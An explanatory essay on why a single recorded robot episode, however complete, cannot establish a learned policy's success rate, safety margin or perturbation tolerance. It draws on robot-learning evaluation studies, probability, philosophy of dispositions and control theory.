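# What a single recorded episode can and cannot show about a robot policy's reliability and robustness

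## What does it mean to call a robot policy reliable or robust?

A robot policy is the rule that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. In current research, the policy is usually a neural network trained on demonstrations in which people steered the robot through the task. Engineers, customers and the public mostly learn about a policy by watching it work, often on video, and some of them call it reliable or robust. Both words describe how the policy would perform on many occasions, but a video shows only one, and it is not obvious how much can be inferred from it about the others.

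Suppose a camera records a robot arm in a kitchen as it reaches for a white cup on the counter, grips it, lifts it, and eleven seconds later sets it upright on a shelf. The recording is as complete as possible, with no cuts, no hidden operator, and a log of every camera image, joint angle and motor command. An engineer can tell from it that this machine was able to do the task, how fast the arm moved, how hard the gripper squeezed and how close the cup came to the edge of the shelf.

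The log of one episode in which a robot arm puts away a cup doesn't directly answer the questions people will have about the policy. A buyer who wants cups put away all day will ask how many in a thousand end up on the floor. A safety engineer will want to know how much heavier or wetter the cup could have been before the arm failed, and what the arm would have done if somebody had bumped it halfway through. Whoever trains the policy will want to know whether it steered the cup into place or succeeded because the cup happened to start in a convenient spot.

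Sergey Levine, a robot-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of the company Physical Intelligence, said in Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) that there is "always a gap" between what somebody can show in a demo and what the robot can do. He asked for "quantitative, large-scale evaluations" in real environments. His own company's demonstrations are an example of the gap. The roboticist Benjie Holson had published a list of 15 household tasks as a challenge, and within a few months Physical Intelligence showed a robot doing 10 of them, including turning a sock inside out. *Understanding AI* (2026) reports that the robot succeeded 52% of the time. The demonstrations were genuine, but somebody who saw each task done once could not have known whether the success rate was 52% or 99%.

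Part of the complaint is about flattering videos. The technology writer Steve Newman points out in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (2026) that viewers might be seeing the one success in 100 attempts, or a scene arranged to avoid whatever the robot can't handle. Ars Technica adds that in many demonstrations a person is controlling the robot remotely. These are good reasons for suspicion. A more honest recording would remove them, but it wouldn't answer the questions about the cup.

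### What happens during an episode

An episode is one attempt at a task, from a starting state to an end; researchers also call it a rollout or a trial. The initial condition, written s₀, is the arrangement of robot, objects and surroundings at the start, including things a person might not think to mention, such as the lighting and the position of the cameras. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a Stanford dissertation, uses the standard notation. The policy π(a|s) gives, for each state s, a probability for each action a that the robot might take. Running it from s₀ produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that actually occurred:

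τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_H)

Here H is the time limit, though the episode can end earlier if the robot finishes. A real robot gets observations, mostly camera images and joint readings, and never the full state. At best, a recording is a complete copy of τ.

The policy runs in a closed loop. It receives an observation, issues an action, and then receives a new observation that depends partly on that action. If the cup slides a centimetre, the next image changes and so does the next action. Many recent policies predict a sequence of h actions, and the robot carries out the first k of them before the policy receives another observation. The policy therefore takes longer to respond to a bump that comes just after an observation than to one that comes just before the next observation.

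Because of the loop, a small change at the start can either die out or grow. As a toy model, suppose the gripper starts e₀ millimetres off its intended path and every step multiplies the error by a factor g, so that after t steps the error is e_t = gᵗ·e₀. After 50 steps, a 1 mm error shrinks to about 0.005 mm if g = 0.9, but grows to about 117 mm if g = 1.1, and the gripper misses the cup. Real errors are far less regular, but they too can shrink or grow. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*, from the robotics newsletter It Can Think, describes small errors that accumulate into different outcomes, and good policies that compensate for them and recover. Policies trained by imitation are particularly prone to growing errors because a mistake can carry the robot into a situation that the demonstrations never covered, where the next prediction is likely to be worse. Agia discusses this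 problem under the name of compounding errors.

Many current policies also draw their actions at random from a learned distribution, so the robot can take different paths on two attempts with the same cup in the same place.

### Success rate

The first thing people usually mean by "reliable" is a high success rate. To define it one needs a test distribution D, which is a stated range of conditions together with how often each occurs. The success rate is then the probability that the policy succeeds in an episode drawn from D:

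p = P(success) = Σᵢ wᵢ qᵢ

where wᵢ is how often initial condition i occurs and qᵢ is the policy's chance of succeeding from it. The qᵢ depend on the policy and the robot. The wᵢ come from whoever defines the test, or from the customer's kitchen.

How much the weights matter is easy to see in an experiment by Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*. They had two policies fold a T-shirt with a pair of robot arms, five times from each of five initial conditions. Policy A succeeded in 72% of its runs and policy B in 80%, which looks like a modest lead for B. But both policies succeeded every time from the first three conditions, so all the failures came from the last two, where A managed 3 runs out of 10 and B managed 5. A tester who happened to try A only on two of the easy conditions and B only on the two hard ones would have reported 100%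 for A and 50% for B, and would have picked the wrong policy. (With so few runs all of these figures are rough estimates of p anyway.)

"Success" needs a definition too. Three members of the same team watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink. The ice went in, but the arm then hesitated over the table and tipped the cup over while putting it down. Two of them called the episode a failure and one called it a success. In another of their tests, a policy had to flip a pancake and serve it on a plate. It managed the flip in all 23 runs but completed the whole task in only 4. Its success rate is therefore 100% if the task ends at the flip and 17% if it includes serving, and a video that stopped after the flip would have made the policy look excellent.

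### Safety margin and perturbation tolerance

"Robust" instead describes how much can go wrong before the policy fails. There are two useful ways to make this precise.

A safety margin is the smallest amount, δ, by which one named condition must get worse than the stated range for the policy to fail. For cup weight, δ is the number of grams above the heaviest cup in the test. Since chance affects the outcome, an engineer has to define failure, for instance as the success rate dropping to half its usual level. Each condition has its own margin, measured in its own units (grams, millimetres, lux of light), so a claim about a robot's safety margin needs to name the condition.

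A policy's perturbation tolerance is the set of disturbances under which it still succeeds. Possible disturbances include pushes, which vary in strength, direction and timing, and changes such as a slippery cup, a moved shelf or a dim lamp, alone or in combination. A safety margin is the distance from ordinary conditions to the edge of this set, measured in one direction. A policy may tolerate a large disturbance but fail under a smaller one of the same kind. For example, an arm might recover when someone moves the cup by ten centimetres, because the policy starts a new grasp, but knock the cup over when someone moves it by one, because the policy continues the old grasp and a finger clips the rim.

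There is some confusion to be had from the word "robustness", which in one part of the literature is the name of a score for a single trajectory. Kress-Gazit and colleagues use it this way when they grade an arm that pushes a bowl across a table. Their rule, written in a formal language for signals that change over time, requires that whenever the contact sensor reads above 100, the gripper's height z is above 0.25, so that the gripper stays off the table. The score of a run is the lowest value that this expression takes at any moment:

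max(100 − contact, z − 0.25)

A positive score means that the run followed the rule. The sensor reads about 20 when nothing touches it, so a run without contact scores about 80, while runs with contact score close to 0. The best scores therefore went to runs in which the arm never touched the bowl it had to push. The score measures how far one run stayed from breaking one rule, but not how hard a knock the policy could have withstood.

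### How the properties come apart

Success rate, margin and tolerance are separate properties, and a policy can be high on one and low on another.

Suppose every cup in the test weighs between 200 and 300 grams, and the policy shelves 99% of them, but its grip is so light that anything above 310 grams slips. The margin for weight is then 10 grams above the heaviest cup tested. A customer whose mugs weigh 350 grams will see almost all of them break, even though the 99% figure is accurate. A second policy has a firm grip but a faulty camera cable, which makes it drop one cup in five. Its success rate is only 80%, but doubling the weight of the cups doesn't change that rate.

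Tolerance of one kind of disturbance is also weak evidence of tolerance of another. A policy trained to recover from pushes can withstand a hard shove and then fail after someone changes a light bulb, because the new bulb alters the images the policy receives. Agia, drawing on earlier studies, describes today's most capable manipulation policies as highly sensitive to an object's shape, position and appearance, to lighting, and to the phrasing of the instruction. None of these disturbances involves force, and a person watching might not notice them.

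That seems to be roughly what happened to one of the T-shirt-folding policies. After their laboratory was reorganised, Kress-Gazit and colleagues ran policy A again from four of the same five initial conditions. It had earlier succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from those four, but now succeeded in 0 of 8. The network was the same, and the team had matched the starting positions. They suspect a shift in the conditions but do not identify which one. The earlier success rate described how the policy performed in the laboratory as it was before the reorganisation.

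Reliability and robustness are properties of a policy together with a robot and a range of conditions. All the measured results may change if the same network runs on an arm with a weaker gripper, or if its camera is moved. "This policy is reliable" is therefore an incomplete claim. A complete one would be something like "on this arm, with cups of 200 to 300 grams in these kitchens by daylight, the policy puts 99% of cups upright on the shelf within thirty seconds."

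In practice, a robot's reliability depends heavily on the range of conditions it faces. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* (2026), a survey of what autonomous robots can do, puts the reliability of certain warehouse robots at over 99%, possibly 99.9%, based on interviews with roboticists. (A robot that handles 1,000 items a day would fail ten times a day at 99% and once at 99.9%.) The robots are this reliable partly because a warehouse stays the same and its owners can design it around them. In a home, people buy new pans and move the furniture, and Epoch AI finds robots less reliable there. It advises reviewers not to infer from a demo that a robot will cope with unfamiliar conditions unless somebody has explicitly tested that.

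### Why recordings carry so much weight

This matters because roboticists use recordings to evaluate and train policies, as well as for publicity. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) ranks robot policies by running them in simulated scenes built from real videos. Crowdworkers then compare pairs of the resulting videos and say which they prefer, and AI models that can interpret images and text also act as judges. Other systems use such judgements in training. *Robometer* is a reward model, a program that learns to score robot behaviour, and its scores are used both to train new policies and to detect failures. In both cases, the judge looks at trajectories, and the verdict is applied to a policy.

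Even a judge who sees two runs accurately can draw the wrong conclusion about the policies behind them. In the bowl-pushing test, Kress-Gazit and colleagues also measured how smoothly the arm moved before it first touched the bowl, on a scale where more negative values mean jerkier motion. One policy's runs ranged from −2.72 to −11.13, and both the smoothest and the jerkiest succeeded. A judge who compared those two runs without knowing their source could reasonably prefer the smoother one, but would be wrong to conclude that it came from a better policy, since the same policy produced both.

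## Why can a perfect recording of one episode not settle these properties?

A verdict on a policy is partly a verdict on episodes that the judge hasn't seen, and even a complete recording of one episode doesn't contain them. The argument has four steps:

1. Success rate, safety margin and perturbation tolerance depend on what would happen in conditions that did not occur during the episode.
2. A recording fixes only what did occur.
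3. Two policies, or two environments, can be alike in every condition that occurred and different in conditions that did not. They then yield the same recording.
4. So nobody can tell from the recording which of them produced it, even if one is reliable and the other is not.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that such lookalikes exist. It is easy to build a pair, though a viewer could reasonably suspect that any policy able to shelve a cup so neatly must be good at shelving cups.

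### Two policies, one recording

Suppose the kitchen arm runs a camera-guided policy that locates the cup in the image, steers the gripper there, and succeeds 99% of the time wherever the cup stands within a 30 cm by 30 cm square of counter. Suppose also that an identical arm runs a playback policy, which ignores the camera and repeats, in order, the motor commands that the camera-guided policy issued in the recorded episode. If the cup is in the same place and nothing else has changed, the second arm reaches, grips and lifts just as the first did. The two logs match line by line, including the camera images, because the camera records whether or not the policy uses the images.

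The difference appears when somebody moves the cup. Suppose the playback arm can grasp the cup only within 1 cm of its original spot. If test positions are spread evenly over the 30 cm square, the playback policy succeeds in about π·1²/30² ≈ 0.35% of episodes. The same recording is therefore compatible with both a 99% success rate and one below 0.5%. Factory arms have long used playback, which works as long as the parts always arrive in the same place.

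The general proof takes one formula. Let D(s₀) be the probability of starting in s₀, and let T(s′|s, a) be the probability that the environment moves to state s′ after action a in state s. The probability of the whole trajectory is then

P(τ) = D(s₀) · ∏ π(aₜ|sₜ) · T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ)

with the product running over the steps from t = 0 to H − 1. Only states that the robot visited and actions that it took appear in it. Take any policy π, then, and define π′ as the policy that matches π in every visited state and opens the gripper in every other state. All the factors stay the same, so π and π′ produce the recording with exactly equal probability. The same trick works on the environment. An icy patch on a part of the counter that the cup never touched changes T, but it doesn't change any factor in the product. (For the playback policy, a clock has to count as part of the state.)

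When a policy samples its actions from a probability distribution, one episode does not even reveal its chance of success from the same initial condition. At each step, the log contains the action the policy drew, but not the others it might have drawn. For example, if the policy had a 10% chance of closing its fingers too early, a recording in which it closed them on time would not show that risk.

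Having a copy of the trained network as well as the recording would certainly help, because an engineer could feed it images of cups in other places and look at the commands that come out. But these would be further tests, and they wouldn't reveal much about the fingertips, which matter in the next example.

### A grip with a margin of 1% or 102%

Two robots can run the same policy and still differ in their safety margins. Suppose two fingers hold a 0.5 kg cup by its sides. Gravity pulls on the cup with about 4.9 newtons (N), so each finger carries about 2.45 N, and each finger presses inward with 5.5 N. What keeps the cup from falling is static friction, the force between surfaces that are not sliding past each other. In the standard simple model, the most that each finger can carry is

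f_max = μN

where N is the pressing force and μ, the friction coefficient, depends on the materials and the state of their surfaces.

With worn fingertips (μ = 0.45), each finger can carry about 2.48 N, about 1% more than its load. With fresh rubber (μ = 0.9), each finger can carry 4.95 N, about 102% more than its load. The robot with worn fingertips would drop the cup if a teaspoon of water were added, while the same squeeze with fresh rubber could hold another 500 grams.

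All the recorded motions and forces are identical in the two cases. Static friction adjusts to the load, up to its limit, so each finger supplies 2.45 N whether the limit is 2.48 N or 4.95 N. The log contains an inward force of 5.5 N, an upward force of 2.45 N, and a cup that doesn't slip. From these numbers an engineer can work out that μ is at least 2.45/5.5, or about 0.446, but they set no upper bound. (The lift has to be gentle, because accelerating the cup upwards adds to the load. With worn fingertips the arm must stay below about 0.09 m/s², which still lets it raise the cup 30 cm in four seconds.)

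More cameras or better force sensors wouldn't help. Even a sensor accurate to a millionth of a newton would measure the same load for both robots. Hidden operators and flattering cuts are different problems because a better recording would expose them.

Real grippers complicate this argument slightly. A close-up might show that the fingertips are new rubber, and an engineer who knows how new rubber usually behaves could infer a wide margin. But that knowledge comes from other people's tests of other grasps. A single episode can still show more than the argument suggests in several ways. For example, soft fingertips may creep slightly before they slip, and a sensitive sensor could detect that movement as an early warning.

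### How much one success is worth

It would be a mistake to conclude that one success is no evidence at all. Suppose an engineer thinks a policy's success rate is either 0.99 or 0.60, and considers the two equally likely. Then the robot succeeds once, in an episode drawn at random from the test distribution. Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change a probability, gives

P(0.99 | success) = (0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.60) ≈ 0.62

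The engineer should move from 50% to about 62%. A success is what a good policy would usually produce, but a mediocre one produces it more often than not, too. A failure would have been much more informative:

| Rival success rate | Chance that the rate is 0.99, after one success | After one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 52% | 9% |
| 0.60 | 62% | 2% |
| 0.10 | 91% | 1% |

One success is strong evidence against a terrible policy, but it barely helps to tell a good policy from an excellent one. A buyer usually needs to know which of those two it is.

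How strongly one success counts against the playback policy depends on how the cup's starting position was chosen. The policy produced a flawless recording, but its success rate is only 0.35%. If a tester placed the cup at random, a playback policy tuned to some unknown spot would almost certainly have missed. The success is then strong evidence against playback, and by the same calculation it should leave that policy with well under a 1% chance of being the one on the arm. This does not affect the proof, where the rival was chosen after the episode to fit the spot where the cup stood. But if a demonstrator knew which spot worked and put the cup there, both policies were practically certain to succeed, and the engineer should stay at about 50%. The recording might be the same in either case, because the starting position was chosen before it began.

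No recording of one episode can prove that a policy is reliable, because some unreliable policy would have produced the same recording. But how seriously to take that possibility depends on how plausible such a policy was beforehand and on how the episode came about.

### What "would" means

The argument depends heavily on the word "would", and philosophers have found it hard to say what such claims mean. Their usual example is a fragile glass. Fragility is a disposition, a property that consists in what a thing would do under certain conditions, and a glass can be fragile for decades without ever breaking. The puzzle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), is that no actual behaviour ever seems necessary for an object to have its dispositions.

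The obvious analysis, which Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed, is that a thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if and only if it would respond that way if it received the stimulus. C. B. Martin attacked this analysis in "Dispositions and Conditionals" (1994) with a machine he called an electro-fink. The machine is connected to a dead wire, and when a conductor touches the wire, the machine makes it "live for the duration of the contact" (quoted in *Minkish dispositions*). So the wire would conduct electricity if a conductor touched it, but while nothing touches it, it is dead and therefore not disposed to conduct.

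A gripper with worn fingertips might squeeze a cup with 5.5 N until it senses the cup sliding, then double the force. A grip of 5.5 N can't hold a 600-gram cup, but the robot would probably still hold one, because the slip would trigger the tighter grip. An engineer who reports a safety margin therefore needs to say whether it applies to the grip at 5.5 N or to the robot with its ability to tighten it.

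David Lewis thought Martin's objection succeeded, and in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) he added the case of a sorcerer who is fond of a particular glass. The sorcerer leaves the glass as it is, but has resolved to cast a protective spell the instant anything strikes it. The glass wouldn't break if struck, but it is an exact duplicate of unprotected glasses from the same production line, which are clearly fragile. Lewis took dispositions to be intrinsic, meaning that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature share them, so he concluded that the protected glass is fragile too.

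For a robot, the sorcerer might be a remote operator who watches every episode and is ready to take over if the cup tilts. If the cup never tilts, the operator does nothing, and the trajectory is the same as it would have been with nobody watching. On Lewis's view, the robot itself must be just as reliable as an identical robot with no operator. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis against such cases. They would say that a glass wrapped in packing material is not disposed to break when struck, but only to break when struck without the packing, and the same reasoning could apply to a supervised robot. Engineers don't need to settle this, as long as they say whether the operator is part of the system whose reliability they report.

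In Lewis's repaired analysis, a thing has a disposition if it has some property B, the causal basis, such that if the stimulus came and the thing kept B for long enough, B and the stimulus together would cause the response. In the grasp example, B would include the surface of the gripper's fingertips. The fresh rubber is physically different from the worn rubber throughout the episode, although the difference has no effect on what happens in it. Two robots can therefore behave identically in the episode and still be physically different.

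David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's proposal is closer to what roboticists measure. They say that a thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the cases in which the stimulus occurs. This handles finks and sorcerers fairly well, since they are absent from most cases, and it explains how one glass can be more fragile than another. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there are infinitely many possible cases, and a proportion of them is very hard to define. A roboticist avoids this problem by stating a test distribution, whose weights determine the proportion.

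Philosophers disagree about the correct analysis of dispositions, but on every account described here, whether a thing has a disposition can depend on what would happen in conditions other than the actual ones. The argument about recordings relies only on that claim. Even Lewis, who rejected the simple analysis, thought it remained a good rough generalisation, since fragile things do mostly break when struck.

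### Skill and luck

People usually ascribe an ability to a robot that shelves cups, and one success is weak evidence of that too. Jaster (2020), in *Agents’ Abilities*, argues that someone has the ability to do a thing if and only if they do it in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to. For example, a darts player can hit the bull's eye if she hits it in enough of the relevant situations in which she intends to. What counts as relevant, and as enough, varies with the context. A robot policy may not have intentions, but Jaster extends the account to abilities such as digestion, where another trigger replaces the intention. For the robot, the trigger could be an instruction to put away the cup.

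Jaster distinguishes the modal success rate, which is the proportion of successes among relevant possible attempts, from the track record, which is the proportion among attempts that actually took place. The ability consists in the modal success rate, and the track record is evidence for it. A single recording gives a track record of one attempt, so the camera-guided and playback policies would both have a track record of 100% after it, despite very different modal success rates.

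Not everyone accepts that the proportion of successful attempts is the right measure. Storrs-Fox (2023), in *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility*, describes Emma, who always manages to take a red sugar ball if she tries, but who occasionally gets distracted before trying. Her ability is slightly fallible even though all her attempts succeed. Similarly, if a policy sometimes freezes before the arm moves and the tester counts only episodes in which the arm moved, the success rate will be too high, so a test should treat each attempt as starting when the instruction is given.

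One success does show that the robot was able to do the task, in a weak sense of "able". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a person who rolls a six with a fair die. The person was able to roll it in the simple sense, because they did it, but they lack an intentional ability, which requires some control over the result. Philosophers still disagree about whether ability requires control, and Mandelkern sets out the conflict between that idea and the equally natural thought that doing something shows you can do it. The recording shows that the robot was able to shelve the cup in the simple sense, but buyers who ask whether it can put away cups usually want more than that.

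According to J. L. Austin, a failure doesn't settle the matter either. In an example that Storrs-Fox discusses, Austin misses a very short putt and insists that he could have holed it on that occasion, in exactly those conditions. If he is right, people sometimes fail even at things they have a good ability to do.

In his work on knowledge, Ernest Sosa calls a performance accurate if it succeeds, adroit if it is competent, and apt if it succeeds because it is competent (*Knowing full well*, 2008). In *The Virtue Epistemologist*, an interview with 3:16 AM, he explains aptness in terms of dispositions, saying that the success has to manifest the agent's competence. His example is an archer who shoots well, but one gust of wind blows the arrow off course and another blows it back. The shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, because it hits the target by luck.

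A complete recording of that shot would include the wind, so a careful viewer could spot the luck. It would also show if a robot let the cup tip and the edge of the shelf righted it. But a beginner might once draw and release exactly as the expert does, sending the arrow along the same path. The beginner couldn't reliably do it again from a different distance or with a different bow, and the viewer can't see that in the recording. The same is true of the playback policy. It shelves the cup accurately, but whether it does so through any competence at handling cups depends on what it would do if the cup were somewhere else.

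### Is a success rate only a long-run frequency?

Some readers might object that a success rate is just how often the robot succeeds in the long run, and that defining it doesn't require dispositions or claims about what would happen in possible situations. *Statistical probabilities* (Fetzer, 1974) traces this frequency view of probability to Hans Reichenbach and Richard von Mises and contrasts it with Karl Popper's propensity view.

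Popper held that a probability is a propensity of an experimental arrangement. In *Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability*, Rosenthal finds two readings of this view in Popper's work. On one of them, the arrangement is disposed to produce each outcome with a characteristic frequency when the experiment is repeated very often. Here the arrangement would be the policy together with the arm, the kitchen and the way cups arrive. Rosenthal objects that probabilities and frequencies are not strictly linked, since a fair die could in principle come up six on every throw, however unlikely that is. The propensity view still fits the argument about the robot's success rate, because it makes that rate a disposition, and one episode is a single manifestation of it.

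On the frequency view, the success rate is the limit of a fraction:

p = lim (n→∞) Sₙ/n

where Sₙ is the number of successes in the first n episodes. The recorded episode contributes 1/n to this fraction, and 1/n shrinks to nothing as n grows. Change the recorded success to a failure and the limit stays exactly the same. One success is therefore compatible with every value of p from 0 to 1. The first step of the argument needs new wording, since the success rate now depends on other actual episodes rather than on merely possible ones, but the conclusion is just as strong.

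Since no robot runs forever, reliability could also mean the success rate over the episodes that actually take place. If the arm attempts 10,000 cups before its owner scraps it, one recorded success leaves the overall rate anywhere from 0.01% to 100%. The recording settles the rate only if the policy runs just once. The rate is then 100%, which is correct but doesn't help someone decide whether to run the policy again.

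Measuring a frequency also requires a rule for what counts as another episode of the same kind. Kress-Gazit and colleagues note that nobody can reproduce exactly the same conditions with a physical robot. The cup may be slightly to the left, or the light may have changed. The evaluator has to decide which variations belong in the series, which means choosing a test distribution.

Safety margins are harder to fit into the frequency view. Suppose the owner never gives the arm a cup heavier than 300 grams. Then there is no frequency of success with 310-gram cups and, on that view, no fact about whether the arm could have held one. But a technician who replaces worn fingertips before any cup has fallen is acting on what would have happened with the old ones.

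## When does one episode tell more than this?

Engineers sometimes learn a great deal from a single run. One dropped cup can disprove a manufacturer's promise, and an inspector may pass a crane after it has lifted one very heavy weight. In such cases, something besides the recording connects what happened with what would have happened under other conditions. That connection differs from case to case, and it doesn't always hold for a robot that runs a learned policy.

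### One failure

A single episode can refute a claim about every episode. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its arm never drops a cup weighing under 300 grams, and a recording shows the arm dropping one that weighs 250. The claim is false, however often the arm succeeds afterward. A success can refute a claim in the same way. If somebody claimed that no robot could turn a sock inside out, one recording of a robot doing it would refute that.

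Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, call the search for such an exception falsification. It is easier than verification, which has to cover every starting state, and needs fewer assumptions about the policy. The rules of an annual competition for programs that check neural networks reflect the same asymmetry. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), when two programs disagree about whether a network can break its specification, the one claiming a violation must supply the input that causes it. The organisers then run the network on that input, and a clear violation settles the dispute.

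Nobody can re-run a physical episode that exactly. A recorded failure refutes the manufacturer's claim only if the episode met the claim's conditions, and it reveals a weakness in the policy only if the policy was at fault rather than, for example, a loose cable. One failure also doesn't establish a failure rate, since the recording could come from a policy that fails once in 10,000 episodes or from one that fails every other time. If the episode was chosen at random, the failure favours the less reliable policy by 5,000 to 1. If someone chose it because it was the only failure in 10,000 recordings, it doesn't favour that policy at all.

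A failure can also put an upper limit on a safety margin. If the arm drops a 340-gram cup because the cup is too heavy, and chance plays little part, the arm's margin above 300 grams is at most 40 grams. A push that knocks a robot over is outside the robot's perturbation tolerance, at least sometimes.

### One success under harsher conditions

In a proof-load test, an inspector loads a crane with more weight than it will carry in service. If the crane holds, the inspector concludes that it would hold any lighter load. If the heaviest cup in the kitchen weighs 300 grams, the equivalent test for the arm would be to have it shelve one 400-gram cup.

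The extra assumption is monotonicity, which means that performance only ever gets worse as the load increases. If q(w) is the chance of success with a cup of weight w, then

q(w₁) ≥ q(w₂) whenever w₁ < w₂

If chance also plays almost no part, so that q is close to 0 or 1 at each weight, one success at 400 grams shows a margin of at least 100 grams. (Lifting a 750-gram cup with the same squeeze would have shown whether the fingertips were fresh or worn, because worn ones slip at a little over 500 grams.) If chance does play a part, the 400-gram test is weaker, because an arm that drops two out of three 400-gram cups can still pass it.

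Monotonicity is plausible for fingers and motors, since a heavier cup always needs more friction and torque. It is much less plausible for a learned policy, which tends to do best in situations that resemble its training demonstrations, even when those aren't the physically easiest. Suppose people demonstrated the task only with full mugs weighing about 400 grams. The policy would learn a firm squeeze that suits full mugs, pass the proof-load test, and then crush an empty paper cup. Lighting conditions are even harder to rank by difficulty. A policy that works on a dim evening may still fail in bright sunshine, which casts hard shadows that the demonstrations may not have included.

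A proof-load test can establish a safety margin for one condition if the hardware sets the limit. Passing separate tests doesn't show that a policy can handle their conditions combined, since one that can handle a heavy cup or a wet counter alone may fail when they occur together. The test would also give a lower bound on the success rate if its condition were at least as hard as every condition in the test distribution, but for a home kitchen there may be no such condition.

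### A recording with many attempts in it

An eight-hour recording of an arm putting away 2,000 cups is a single file, and arguably a single episode if the task is to keep the kitchen tidy all day. But it contains 2,000 attempts, so an engineer can count the failures.

*HolidayFactory 1.0* (Holiday Robotics, 2026) introduces seven simulated factory tasks in which the robot does job after job without a scene reset. If the jobs were independent, a policy with a 95% success rate would complete 20 in a row only 36% of the time, and a policy with a 99% rate would do so 82% of the time. A flawless run of 20 would therefore be about 2.3 times as likely with the better policy, while a single success would be only 1.04 times as likely. The company still advises treating the whole run as one statistical unit, because each job starts from the state that earlier jobs left behind.

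For one long recording to replace many separate ones, the process has to be ergodic. This means that the average over time, along almost any single run, equals the average over all the runs there could have been:

lim (T→∞) (1/T) Σ f(xₜ) = E[f(x)]

Here f(xₜ) is 1 if attempt t succeeds and 0 if it fails, and E is the average over the situations that the process produces in the long run. Roughly, the process must keep returning to every kind of situation that matters.

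Even a long recording can easily fail to show a robot's overall success rate. Suppose that on half of all mornings, the camera settles slightly out of line when the owner switches the arm on, and stays that way until evening. The arm shelves 99% of cups on good days and 60% on bad ones. Its overall success rate is 79.5%, but a recording of one day would show about 99% or about 60%, however long the day was. Wear and breakage cause the same problem because the robot never returns to its earlier condition.

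Even when the process is ergodic, the average covers only the situations that recur. If nobody in that kitchen owns a 350-gram mug, years of footage will include no attempt to lift one. A long recording can therefore show the arm's success rate in that kitchen's conditions and its tolerance of the disturbances that occurred there. Finding its safety margins requires testing it outside those conditions.

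### One trajectory that identifies a whole system

Control theory has a result that seems to get around this limit. It concerns linear time-invariant systems, in which the next state is always the same weighted sum of the current state and the current input. For a single joint with position x and motor command u, that could be

xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + b·uₜ

Suppose an engineer's log of the joint shows u = 1 and x = 2 at every step. The log fits a = 0.5 and b = 1, since 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2, but it fits a = 0.9 and b = 0.2 equally well. With a = 0.5, half of any disturbance disappears at each step, but with a = 0.9 only a tenth does. Now suppose the joint starts at x = 0 and receives the inputs 1, 0, 1. The first joint would move to 1, 0.5 and 1.25, and the second to 0.2, 0.18 and 0.362. The engineer can solve for a and b from this log, then calculate how the joint would respond to any input from any starting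 position, including positions it has never visited.

The second log is more useful because its inputs vary. Control theorists call a sequence of single-number inputs persistently exciting of order K if its stretches of K consecutive values, treated as vectors, span K-dimensional space. For K = 2, the steady input gives only (1, 1), while the varied one gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), which span the plane.

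Willems' fundamental lemma generalises the example. van Waarde, De Persis and colleagues (2020), in *Willems' Fundamental Lemma for State-space Systems and its Extension to Multiple Datasets*, explain that one trajectory of a linear system is enough to construct all the others if the system is controllable (inputs can steer it to any state) and the input is persistently exciting (varied enough). They extend the result to several short recordings that are varied enough collectively. For a system with n state variables and trajectories of L steps, the input must be persistently exciting of order n + L. A seven-joint arm has seven inputs and 14 state variables, a position and a velocity for each joint. Covering trajectories of 50 steps therefore requires at least (7 + 1) × (14 + 50) − 1 = 511 samples, or about ten seconds of recording at 50 samples a second. If the arm and everything it touched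 were linear, a recording as short as the one of the white cup could in principle be enough to calculate all three properties.

The conditions are strict, though. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Data-Driven Modeling and Control* (2020) points out that the lemma is exact only when there is no noise. If the system isn't controllable, the recording may cover only trajectories that start from states the inputs can reach, according to *On Controllability and Persistency of Excitation in Data-Driven Control* (2021). Kitchens are also not linear, since a cup moves if a finger touches it but stays put if the finger misses by a millimetre. *Willems' Fundamental Lemma for Nonlinear Systems with Koopman Linear Embedding* (2024) extends the lemma to nonlinear systems that become exactly linear when described with extra variables, but an engineer would need a reason to think a kitchen is such a system.

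The lemma covers unvisited states only because a linear system follows the same rule in every state. We can work out the numbers in that rule from the log, but the log can't show whether a different rule applies elsewhere, such as on an icy patch.

A recording of a running policy also tends to lack the necessary variety, because the policy chooses the inputs. If it always sets u = −c·x, the joint follows xₜ₊₁ = (a − bc)·xₜ, and an engineer who knows neither a nor b can work out only a − bc, however long the log is. To separate a from b, somebody has to add inputs that the policy wouldn't have chosen.

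### Margins measured within the recording

Many logs contain numbers that look like safety margins, such as how close the arm came to a vase. The robustness score that Kress-Gazit and colleagues used for the bowl-pushing arm is a general version of this idea. The score comes from a formal language called signal temporal logic, and the rules for computing it, as *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) gives them, are short:

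- For "x is above c" at one moment, the score is x − c.
- For "A and B", it is the lower of the two scores.
- For "always A", it is the lowest score of A at any time in the period.
- For "eventually A", it is the highest score of A at any time in the period.

Suppose the requirement is that the gripper always stays more than 5 cm from a vase, and that the cup eventually comes within 3 cm of its place on the shelf. The log contains these distances:

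| Time (seconds) | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper to vase (cm) | 30 | 18 | 9 | 14 | 25 |
| Cup to its place (cm) | 60 | 41 | 22 | 8 | 1 |

For the vase, each score is the distance minus 5, and the lowest is 9 − 5 = 4. For the shelf, each score is 3 minus the distance, and the highest is 3 − 1 = 2. The run's score is the lower of these two, 2 cm. It is positive, so the run met the requirement.

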